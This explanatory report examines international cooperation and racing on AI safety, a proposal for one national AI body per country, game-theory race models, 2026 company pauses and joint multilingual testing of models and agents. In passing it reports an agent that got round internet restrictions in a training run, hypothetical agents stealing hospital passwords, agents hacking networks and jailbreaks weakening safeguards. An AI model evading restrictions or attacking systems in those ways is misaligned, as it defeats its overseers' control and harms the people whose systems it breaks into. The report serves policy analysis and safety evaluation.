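# International cooperation or competition in AI safety, and the proposal for one national AI body per country

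## What are countries choosing between, and what is the single-body proposal?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Governments that discuss it consider three kinds of harm. An accident happens when a system fails at its intended task, as when a dispatch model sends ambulances to the wrong address. Misuse happens when a person uses a working system to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Loss of control happens when a system acts outside its operators' limits and they cannot readily stop it.

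Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the risk of losing control of AI. According to the Hungarian news report *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (Infostart, 2026), 400 scientists from 34 countries called in October 2026 for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish a register of serious incidents. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the call. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not, because he sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering mistakes. Even if he is right, people in other countries may need to hear about a mistake quickly.

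Governments worry most about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that firms build on them. A company can train such a model in one country and sell access to it almost everywhere, so the harm may fall in a country whose regulators have no authority over the developer. A firm that dislikes strict rules can also move to a country with looser ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both problems among the reasons for coordination. Government decisions also affect other countries. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how a US government decision made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

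Governments can deal with all this together, or each can try to build the most advanced systems first and treat safety as a national matter. The second option risks an AI race, in which developers or states cut safety work because they fear a rival will build these systems first.

The United States is home to most of the leading developers and relies for now on promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House agreement on voluntary safety measures, which, as Infostart notes, left open how they would carry them out. China, its main rival, is founding its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, which its technology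 commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considers fit for the risks. The middle powers, countries with diplomatic weight but few or no frontier developers, began to speak up in September 2026, when Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission as backers. The AI companies hold most of the information about how their systems behave and fail, as the London think tank Chatham House points out, and they have begun to publish their own proposals for regulation.

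### Four kinds of cooperation

People who favour cooperation on AI safety may mean any of four things by it, and a state can want one and refuse another.

Sharing research requires the least commitment from countries, because they can share a test method without agreeing to act on the results. Much of this sharing happens through AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test AI models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. The institutes already work together on benchmarks, evaluations and joint testing, according to Chatham House.

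Sharing warnings means that a government that learns of a dangerous fault or an ongoing attack tells others while they can still act. A proposal in Just Security, a law and policy journal, would have the institutes of seven jurisdictions, including Britain, the United States, the EU and India, form a rapid response network with China. They would bind themselves to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. Separate agreements between governments would go further and oblige counterparts abroad to respond as far as their domestic capabilities allow.

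Common rules hold developers in different countries to the same standards. Proposals range from voluntary standards to mandatory testing. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan OpenAI published on 21 September 2026 for the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards, building on the network of safety institutes. The standards would cover human oversight of automated AI research, ways to measure such research, and common severity levels for incidents. OpenAI said explicitly that they would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to adopt them. The Finnish-Norwegian call, made the same day, goes further. According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026), its signatories want mandatory testing before deployment. They also ask UN members to explore an institution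 that could set standards and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The newspaper reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of signatories.

Common rules may not need an agreement. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told The Economist (*Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*) that America should set up its own testing body and that other countries would comply to keep access to American technology and the American market. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, prefers an international forum under US leadership. *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) summarises his op-ed, which proposes making the technology available to the nations and companies that take part and follow the rules. Both proposals make access conditional on cooperation, and Washington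 would control that access.

Agreed limits on development are the most demanding kind of cooperation. States promise not to build certain systems, or to stop at a certain point until they can show that continuing is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals of this type, which set risk thresholds and require safety assurances above them. One argument for a treaty over domestic law is that states under competitive pressure may neglect safety unless others accept the same restraint. Another is verification, which means checking that a party has kept its promises without relying on its word. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so one country can hardly do this alone. Support for limits has spread to people inside the industry. IFP, a US think tank, cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government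 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the field differently, counting the sharing of AI's benefits as a separate function of international governance, alongside scientific understanding, common standards and collective security. In Altman's forum, access to the technology is the reward for accepting safety rules, although it is not a safety measure in itself.

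A state usually loses little by cooperating on research, such as by sharing a test method, but accepting limits on AI may mean giving up a lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds some general drawbacks of coordination, which constrains sovereignty, leaves countries less room to try different rules, and can require long negotiations between governments with divergent values. Governments therefore cooperate selectively. IFP's recommendations combine competition and cooperation. It wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America, to support AI leadership, and it wants Washington to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures.

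Rivals have most reason to cooperate where they fear the same thing. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP, names shared fears that include biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that their operators cannot control. There is some evidence that China has such fears. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Shared fears don't stop either country from competing over chips, markets or military uses, but they do suggest that an agreement to share warnings could survive a rivalry that would cause an agreement on limits to fail.

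### The proposal and where it comes from

Under the single-body proposal, each country would name one national body for AI. Foreign partners would deal with that body instead of working out which ministry, agency or regulator is responsible for each part of the subject. This would reduce delays.

The single-body proposal seems to have no founding text. People with different worries have made similar suggestions. Jon Truby, a scholar of AI law at the National University of Singapore, comes closest to stating it plainly. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, he writes, "Every country should name a 24/7 AI emergency contact point." His models are the round-the-clock contact points that police forces use under cybercrime conventions, the notification duties in nuclear accident treaties, and the international health rules. He wants the UN to oversee the system, without a new super-agency.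 He also insists that the definition of an AI emergency include cases where officials only suspect that AI is involved, since the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage.

In a related proposal from February 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, called for a regional AI crisis liaison network, "a technical hotline for the algorithmic age" (Tang, 2026). It would extend the contact arrangements that computer emergency teams already use in the Asia-Pacific. At the domestic level, Chatham House proposes giving AI safety institutes formal roles in crisis response and making them public technical authorities. It warns that this would require politicians to deal with competing national authorities. The campaign group ControlAI goes furthest. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a template brief for use in any country, would turn the institutes into independent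 regulators with the power to license and shut down AI systems.

Countries could each have a single national AI body without creating a single world body, or the reverse. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2024 that the search for a single global AI institution had faded, and expected a patchwork of overlapping ones. The 22 leaders behind the Finnish-Norwegian call have since reopened the question. In a patchwork, a single national body might help a country take the same position in every forum, though each forum might prefer to hear from the specialist ministry. In a single world institution, each country would still need someone to represent it. A former chief of staff at the OECD, writing in IPS Journal in October 2026, draws a comparison with the Basel Committee, where the world's banking supervisors meet, and argues that it works because its members have roughly the same mandate at home.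 AI has no equivalent, since only a few countries have an AI ministry and those ministries lack the capacity to investigate or sanction companies.

A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, favours filling this gap with a federated network in which institutes of several kinds act as trusted nodes. It argues that stronger regional capacity may prove more valuable than isolated national institutions, and gives Smart Africa's AI council as one example. This is a serious alternative for a small state with few AI specialists, since a regional office could respond at night when a national one could not.

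A national AI body might help in two ways. It might let countries that already want to cooperate do so faster, which is what Truby claims named coordinators and ready channels would do. It might also make reluctant countries more willing to cooperate, but that would need a separate argument, because a government that is easy to reach can still refuse.

### Contact point, coordinating body, lead regulator, sole regulator

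How much a single body could do depends on the powers its government gives it. Suppose Japan's AI safety institute discovers AI agents, running on a popular American model, stealing passwords from hospital networks in several countries, and warns one of those countries. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, lists choices that officials there may then face: whether to halt access to the model, warn similar laboratories, give technical details to the people who maintain the affected software, measure the spread, or alert other governments. Those choices require different legal powers, which few countries give to a single office.

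A contact point receives and passes on messages from abroad but decides nothing. Its duty officer would confirm that the warning is genuine, then wake someone at the cyber agency and someone at the health ministry. If each assumes that the other is acting, the duty officer can only call them again.

A coordinating body can convene other agencies, set them deadlines and give one national answer. It would put both offices on the same call, demand a joint plan by noon on Sunday and tell Tokyo what the country intends to do. It could not give orders to the developer or a hospital. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency a similar job, coordinating emergency containment, along with the authority to obtain the information it needs to investigate the cause.

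A body's expertise does not determine its place on this scale. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the safety institutes, the federal government's primary institution for frontier AI safety. But according to the passage Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments". It could give Tokyo a lot of information about the model, but would have to ask another body to stop it.

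A lead regulator decides most AI matters, while other agencies keep authority over their own fields. On the Saturday night, it could itself order the developer to hand over logs and suspend the agents' access to the country's networks. The health regulator would still decide whether hospitals may keep using the affected equipment, and the police would decide whether to open a criminal inquiry. Hassabis's American testing body might grow into something like a lead regulator for frontier models. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private agency that regulates brokers with powers the state has delegated to it, because he thinks an ordinary government agency would move too slowly. A private body might well test a model faster, but a foreign government would probably want a ministry's assurance before relying on a promise.

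A sole regulator holds all of a country's regulatory powers over AI. It could make every one of those decisions that same night, including the one about hospital equipment, without asking another agency. Hardly anyone proposes this in full, but ControlAI's regulator comes close for frontier AI. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Large data centres would need a licence to operate, and so would firms that build applications on a licensed model, though approval would be automatic if the application added no significant capability. A safety board could order the shutdown of a model or an application. The brief leaves medicines and policing with the agencies that handle them, so the regulator would still share the hospital case with others. If the developer is American, a shutdown order from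 another country might reach only the service sold in that country, leaving the agents running elsewhere until the US government or the company acted.

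## Why might countries race on AI even if all would prefer to go slower?

Two governments can both want AI development to slow down and still speed it up, because neither controls what the other does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices, helps work out when this will happen.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to develop frontier AI carefully or to rush. Each outcome gets a score for how good it is for a country, counting its security, its income and any disaster it suffers. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1. A country that is careful while the other rushes gets 0. Each country would therefore rather both were careful than both rushed. Whether they rush depends on the remaining score, which is the one for a country that rushes alone.

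| A country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, if rushing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, if rushing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a country gets 4 for rushing alone, it gains by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a rushing one. Both countries reason this way, so both rush and get 1, when they could have had 3 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. Promises don't help, because a government that fully believed its rival's promise to be careful would still gain by rushing.

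Now suppose rushing alone is worth only 2, because an accident would hit the country that rushed too. Care is then better against a careful rival, 3 to 2, while rushing is still better against a rushing rival. The choice therefore depends on the probability, p, that the rival is careful. Care is worth 3p on average, and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so care is at least as good whenever p is one half or more. This game is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Two countries in a stag hunt can settle on care, but they can also get stuck rushing merely because each doubts the other.

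The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of an accident is low enough. Suppose that winning alone is worth 4 without an accident and 0 with one, and the other payoffs stay the same. With a 50% chance of an accident, rushing alone is worth 2 on average, as in the stag hunt above. If the chance is 40%, a country should be careful only if it is at least 62.5% sure that its rival will be too. At 25% it would have to be certain, and below that it should rush whatever its rival does. Two advisers who disagree only about whether a rushed system has a 20% or a 50% chance of a serious accident would give their government opposite advice.

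Much of the dispute about racing is over which of these games countries are playing. People who want their government to try to win the race tend to think that the first country to build very advanced AI will gain a large and lasting advantage, and that it can manage the accidents. People who want restraint tend to think an accident would harm the country that caused it. Yann LeCun's disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio over recent incidents is partly about how likely an accident is.

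The benefit of being first is also uncertain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. The race may also have no end, so the leader would have to keep defending its lead. If rivals compete repeatedly, each can punish the other for rushing, which reduces the gain from rushing and can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Very fast progress would weaken this effect, because a single round might decide the outcome.

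### How racing lowers safety

In these games a country is either careful or not, and neither country starts ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman dropped both simplifications in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability, a random number between zero and some ceiling. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

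In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number that is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team can improve its chance of winning by lowering its safety level a little, but this makes disaster more likely if it wins. The teams keep adjusting until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the capability ceiling divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a ceiling of 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams would each choose 1, which is completely safe, while five would each choose 0.4, which gives a 60% chance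 of disaster.

The ceiling on capability determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. Dropping a few precautions rarely changes the result when capabilities vary widely, because the more capable team will usually win anyway, but when capabilities hardly vary, the most reckless team wins.

Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely in the model. With two teams again, a ceiling of 2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, one third if each team knows only its own, and five twelfths (about 42%) if every team knows all of them.

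Suppose, for example, that two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team expects to be ahead, chooses a safety level of 0.9 and wins with a 10% risk of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team sees that its rival is close behind and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. This knowledge can also lower the risk. If the weaker team had a capability of 0.5, the leader would see that it could take full precautions and still win, and the risk would fall to zero. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities at these settings, however, the knowledge raises the risk, because the increase in close races outweighs the reduction in uneven ones.

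This result does not always hold. If enmity and the ceiling are both 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% under full knowledge and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version. Halving it in the first example, with the ceiling still at 2, cuts the risk under full knowledge from 42% to about 23%.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Research also involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds to the model. A number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 73% chance at 10. At very high decisiveness the leader is certain to win, as in the older model.

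Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities depends on how much luck affects who wins the race. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness, the degree to which capability rather than luck determines the winner, is above about 6. Below that, a country gains little by cutting corners even in a close race, so public knowledge is safer. When capabilities are private, a country that thinks it is behind may gamble.

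They illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Better information might have prevented that build-up. In the space race, however, information intensified the competition. The launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that their rival was close, and they sped up.

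Emery-Xu and colleagues give four such cases, one for each combination of public or private knowledge and a large or small gap. They chose the cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. For example, they use South Africa's secret nuclear programme to represent a small gap with a capable leader, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the superpowers' arsenals.

It is also hard to say how decisive the AI race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident the competitors are. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942, the Americans and British could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and spending and secrecy had grown. Confident forecasts about AI could therefore make the race more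 dangerous if governments conclude that a few months' lead will decide the outcome.

In another version of the race, the loser can cause a disaster as well as the winner. This seems closer to AI, since a company in second place can lose control of a system during testing. It also makes matters worse, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them.

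*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe marked as preliminary, models the race as a series of rounds in which two countries learn more about a technology. In each round, a country can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Losing the race is bad in this model, but a disaster is always worse.

In Stafford and colleagues' analysis, a close race is sometimes safer, because a very hostile country that is behind but still has some chance may gamble on a technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. A country far behind gives up, and one that is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should help the weaker side. They think it may be more effective to reduce the hostility, or to use rewards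 and penalties to keep both sides from deploying.

The model also implies that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both countries always use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, both wait until they are level and then use the weaker version. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the risk of the whole race, because it would tempt both countries to use their most powerful version. The problem shrinks when enmity is high, since hostile countries would probably have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

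In some of their calculations, a country is willing to hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same, as in the stag hunt, although the race modelled here is much more complicated. The three models give different results on whether close races are dangerous and whether openness helps, but in all of them more enmity never reduces the risk and usually increases it.

### What makes cooperation easier

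Askell and colleagues list five factors that make AI companies more willing to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to countries, and each factor corresponds to a number in the two games.

| Factor | Meaning | Number in the games |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side expects the other to be careful | The probability p |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 3 |
| Low exposure | A side that is careful alone loses little | 0 |
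| Low advantage | A side that rushes alone gains little | 4 or 2 |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both rush | 1 |

Which factor to work on depends on the game. If a country's confidence that its rival will be careful rises from 40% to 60%, it should switch from rushing to care in the stag hunt but keep rushing in the prisoner's dilemma. A 2-point penalty for rushing alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, and trust would then start to matter. Lowering the payoff for mutual rushing to 0 would make care the better choice in the stag hunt if there were any chance that the rival would be careful, but it would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. More generally, Askell and colleagues write that every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but only some of those that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

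A leading country can also give its rival a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, presents a related model in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes such a deal needs no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it.

Askell and colleagues think that developers can build trust by being open about their intentions and actions. This is compatible with the finding that knowing a rival's capabilities can increase the danger, because a government could learn that its rival tests every model before release without learning how good the rival's best model is. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a detailed safety test or a report of an incident in which AI agents broke into someone's network also shows what a model can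 do. Test methods are probably the easiest thing to share without revealing who is ahead.

Askell and colleagues name several limits to this approach. Developers can take more or less care over safety, rather than simply taking care or not. A developer may also neglect safety without deciding to rush, because it failed to foresee a problem. And it may be unclear whether someone has kept an agreement, which leaves the others unsure whether to retaliate.

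### What the companies did in 2026

The best recent evidence about racing comes from companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary safety policy since 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company promised in early versions to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that promise. In a statement quoted by the news site Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

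Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, the general term for traps like those in the two games. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it can match or exceed their precautions.

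Anthropic used to promise to be careful whatever anyone else did, but its new promise resembles the behaviour of a doubtful player in a stag hunt, who will be careful once sure that the others will be too. The condition about a lead also fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when it knows its rival is close. But a company that thought it was in a prisoner's dilemma could publish the same policy and give up little, because the conditions may rarely hold. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they do.

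The change may also have damaged trust, the first of the five factors. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from AI companies worthless. If they are right, a rival has less reason to believe the next promise, and so less reason to be careful itself.

Yet between July and September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work without an agreement that the other would too. For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according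 to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even if its policy did not require it. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models after an agent got round the internet restrictions in a training run, the Press Trust of India reported.

The pauses are hard to explain if rushing is always better. They followed security failures, and a company whose system attacks someone else's network can expect angry customers, lawsuits and official inquiries. For this kind of accident, at least, the company seems to bear enough of the damage to make care worthwhile, even if its rival doesn't promise to be careful too.

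The summer pauses support few further conclusions. They lasted weeks and covered part of each company's work, so the companies may have lost little ground. Both were also dealing with security problems at about the same time, which made it less likely that either would fall far behind. Neither has shown that it would stop for a year while a competitor caught up, and Anthropic's new policy suggests that it would not.

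These are also firms, not states. Askell and colleagues argue that established industries such as pharmaceuticals avoid a race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. Nothing that strong restrains a great power, and a government may fear that losing the race will endanger the country's security, whereas a company would mostly lose business. In the models, that means more enmity and more risk. But a state also bears more of the harm from an accident, because a firm can lose no more than it owns while a government has to deal with damage to its whole population. This brings the state's position closer to the stag hunt. A government can also order all its companies to slow down together, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival.

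Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks people give up on coordination too easily. In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), she notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, yet all keep building it. They are rich, clever and well connected, and she asks whether they would really fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out verification, if they decided together to pause. She accepts that China's leader is one of those people, but asks what exactly would stop them from winning him over. Perhaps he won't talk to them, or they have nothing he wants, but she thinks people shouldn't just assume so.

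Grace's argument is strongest if the leaders are in a stag hunt, where each would go slower if confident that the others would too. A few conversations might provide that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still have a reason to break any agreement they reached. Grace asks whether the leaders could solve verification but doesn't show how they would, and a pause among four companies would also have to hold for competitors outside the talks. Three of the four men did publicly back a slower pace in September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, which makes her question about the obstacle harder to dismiss. But agreeing on which training runs to stop and letting a rival check would be much harder than backing a slower pace.

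## What do countries gain by working together on AI safety?

Most arguments for cooperating on AI safety are for much less than a pause in AI development. According to these arguments, countries can protect each other, save each other work and warn each other while they continue to compete. Each argument depends on conditions that aren't always met, and governments have now done enough joint work to check some of those conditions.

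### Protecting people in other countries

Both the harm from AI and the benefits of preventing it cross borders. If a company trains its model to refuse to help design pathogens, people are safer in every country where the model is sold. A government that counts only the benefit to its own population will therefore spend too little on safety.

Suppose each of two countries can pay 10 for a safeguard that prevents harm worth 6 at home and 6 in the other country. Neither country would pay alone, because it would lose 4. If both agree to pay, each spends 10 and avoids harm worth 12.

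Countries benefit from each other's safeguards only if those safeguards still work when a system is used abroad. A refusal that a company builds into a model running on its own computers still works for users in other countries. The same refusal is much less reliable in an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, because users can retrain the model to drop it. The agreement also has to include the countries where the danger could start, because even thirty careful governments gain little from each other's rules if the dangerous system comes from a country outside the agreement.

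It is hard to say how much AI harm crosses borders. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that no country can contain AI's risks by itself, so they propose a system centred on the United Nations. They cite a European count of 11,079 cyberattacks between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322 affected several EU countries. That is only about 3%, and the count covers all cyberattacks, whether or not they involved AI. They also show recorded AI incidents rising from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. The monitor behind those figures collects news articles, so part of the rise may come from increased press coverage.

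Countries have reason to work together on AI safety because a few companies sell the same models nearly everywhere, so a fault in one model reaches many countries on the same day.

### Keeping companies from leaving for looser rules

A country that requires expensive safety tests may fear losing its AI companies to a country that doesn't. If both require the same tests, the tests give companies no reason to move.

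This argument applies to rules that depend on where a company develops its models. A rule for everyone who sells in a market, like much of the EU's AI Act, gives a company no reason to move its laboratory, although it might stop selling there. A frontier developer can also move only to a country that can offer the huge data centres, large electricity supply and scarce researchers it needs. Few countries can offer all of these, so common rules matter most among those that can.

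The same fear can lead a government to drop its rules altogether. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) tests three assumptions behind this belief.

Abiri disputes the assumption that a lead gained by deregulating will last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also disputes that regulation slows companies down. He cites a pilot of an American risk-management framework in which 67% of participants said it streamlined their work, and a study in which a regulatory sandbox raised funding for financial start-ups by 15%. Finally, he disputes that winning makes a country more secure. He argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation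 easier in the near term and biological weapons easier later, and that it eventually leads to systems nobody can control. If every country deregulates to keep up with the others, all of them become less safe.

His evidence that regulation doesn't slow companies is weak. The American framework is voluntary, and a sandbox lets firms test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Neither shows how a compulsory licence would affect a frontier developer.

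The essay's main weakness as an argument for cooperation is that Abiri sets cooperation aside and asks only whether deregulation delivers the security it promises. A government that he convinced could regulate its own companies strictly without signing any international agreement. But his point that leads are short-lived does support cooperation. If a rival can match a dangerous capability within months, getting it first protects a country only briefly, and after that the country's safety depends partly on the rival's precautions.

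### Sharing the work of testing

Testing a frontier model takes specialists whom few governments employ and, for some dangers, secret knowledge about weapons. If countries could rely on each other's results, they wouldn't all have to repeat the same tests. This only works if someone has access to the model and different institutes get the same result when they test it.

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes partly to harmonise their methods and duplicate less work, according to a 2024 fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair.

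In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the mandate changed too, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became the network's coordinator. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026. China and India have similar institutes but aren't members.

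The network has run three joint tests.

| When | Models | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and performance in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Responses to five kinds of harmful request in ten languages |
| Published July 2025 | Several models acting as agents, names withheld | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages, and hacking exercises |

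In the first test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that they compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to the way their software read the answers and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. In the reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote their instructions differently, and the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

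The institutes knew these problems were too easy to reveal much about the model, and used them to compare methods. The result still matters to anyone who hopes to rely on a foreign test. A similar mistake in a test of hacking skill could make a dangerous model look safe, and a government that received only the final score would have no way to notice.

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people who knew each language judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though they stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, was the weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages,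 the models sometimes gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

This is the clearest example of something a country would struggle to do alone, because few governments employ people who can judge an AI system's answers in both Telugu and Kiswahili. However, the findings are only indicative, because the institutes did a single run in each language and most languages had few reviewers.

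The third test covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, which used about 1,500 tasks. One model acted safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language and the other in at most 35%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The best results in the earlier test of conversations were about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the figures don't measure how much riskier agents are, but the drop is large enough to investigate.

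The institutes also used two AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. The models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. Countries therefore can't save much labour yet by leaving this work to AI models. In the hacking exercises, which Britain led, software faults occurred in 13 to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the agents can do.

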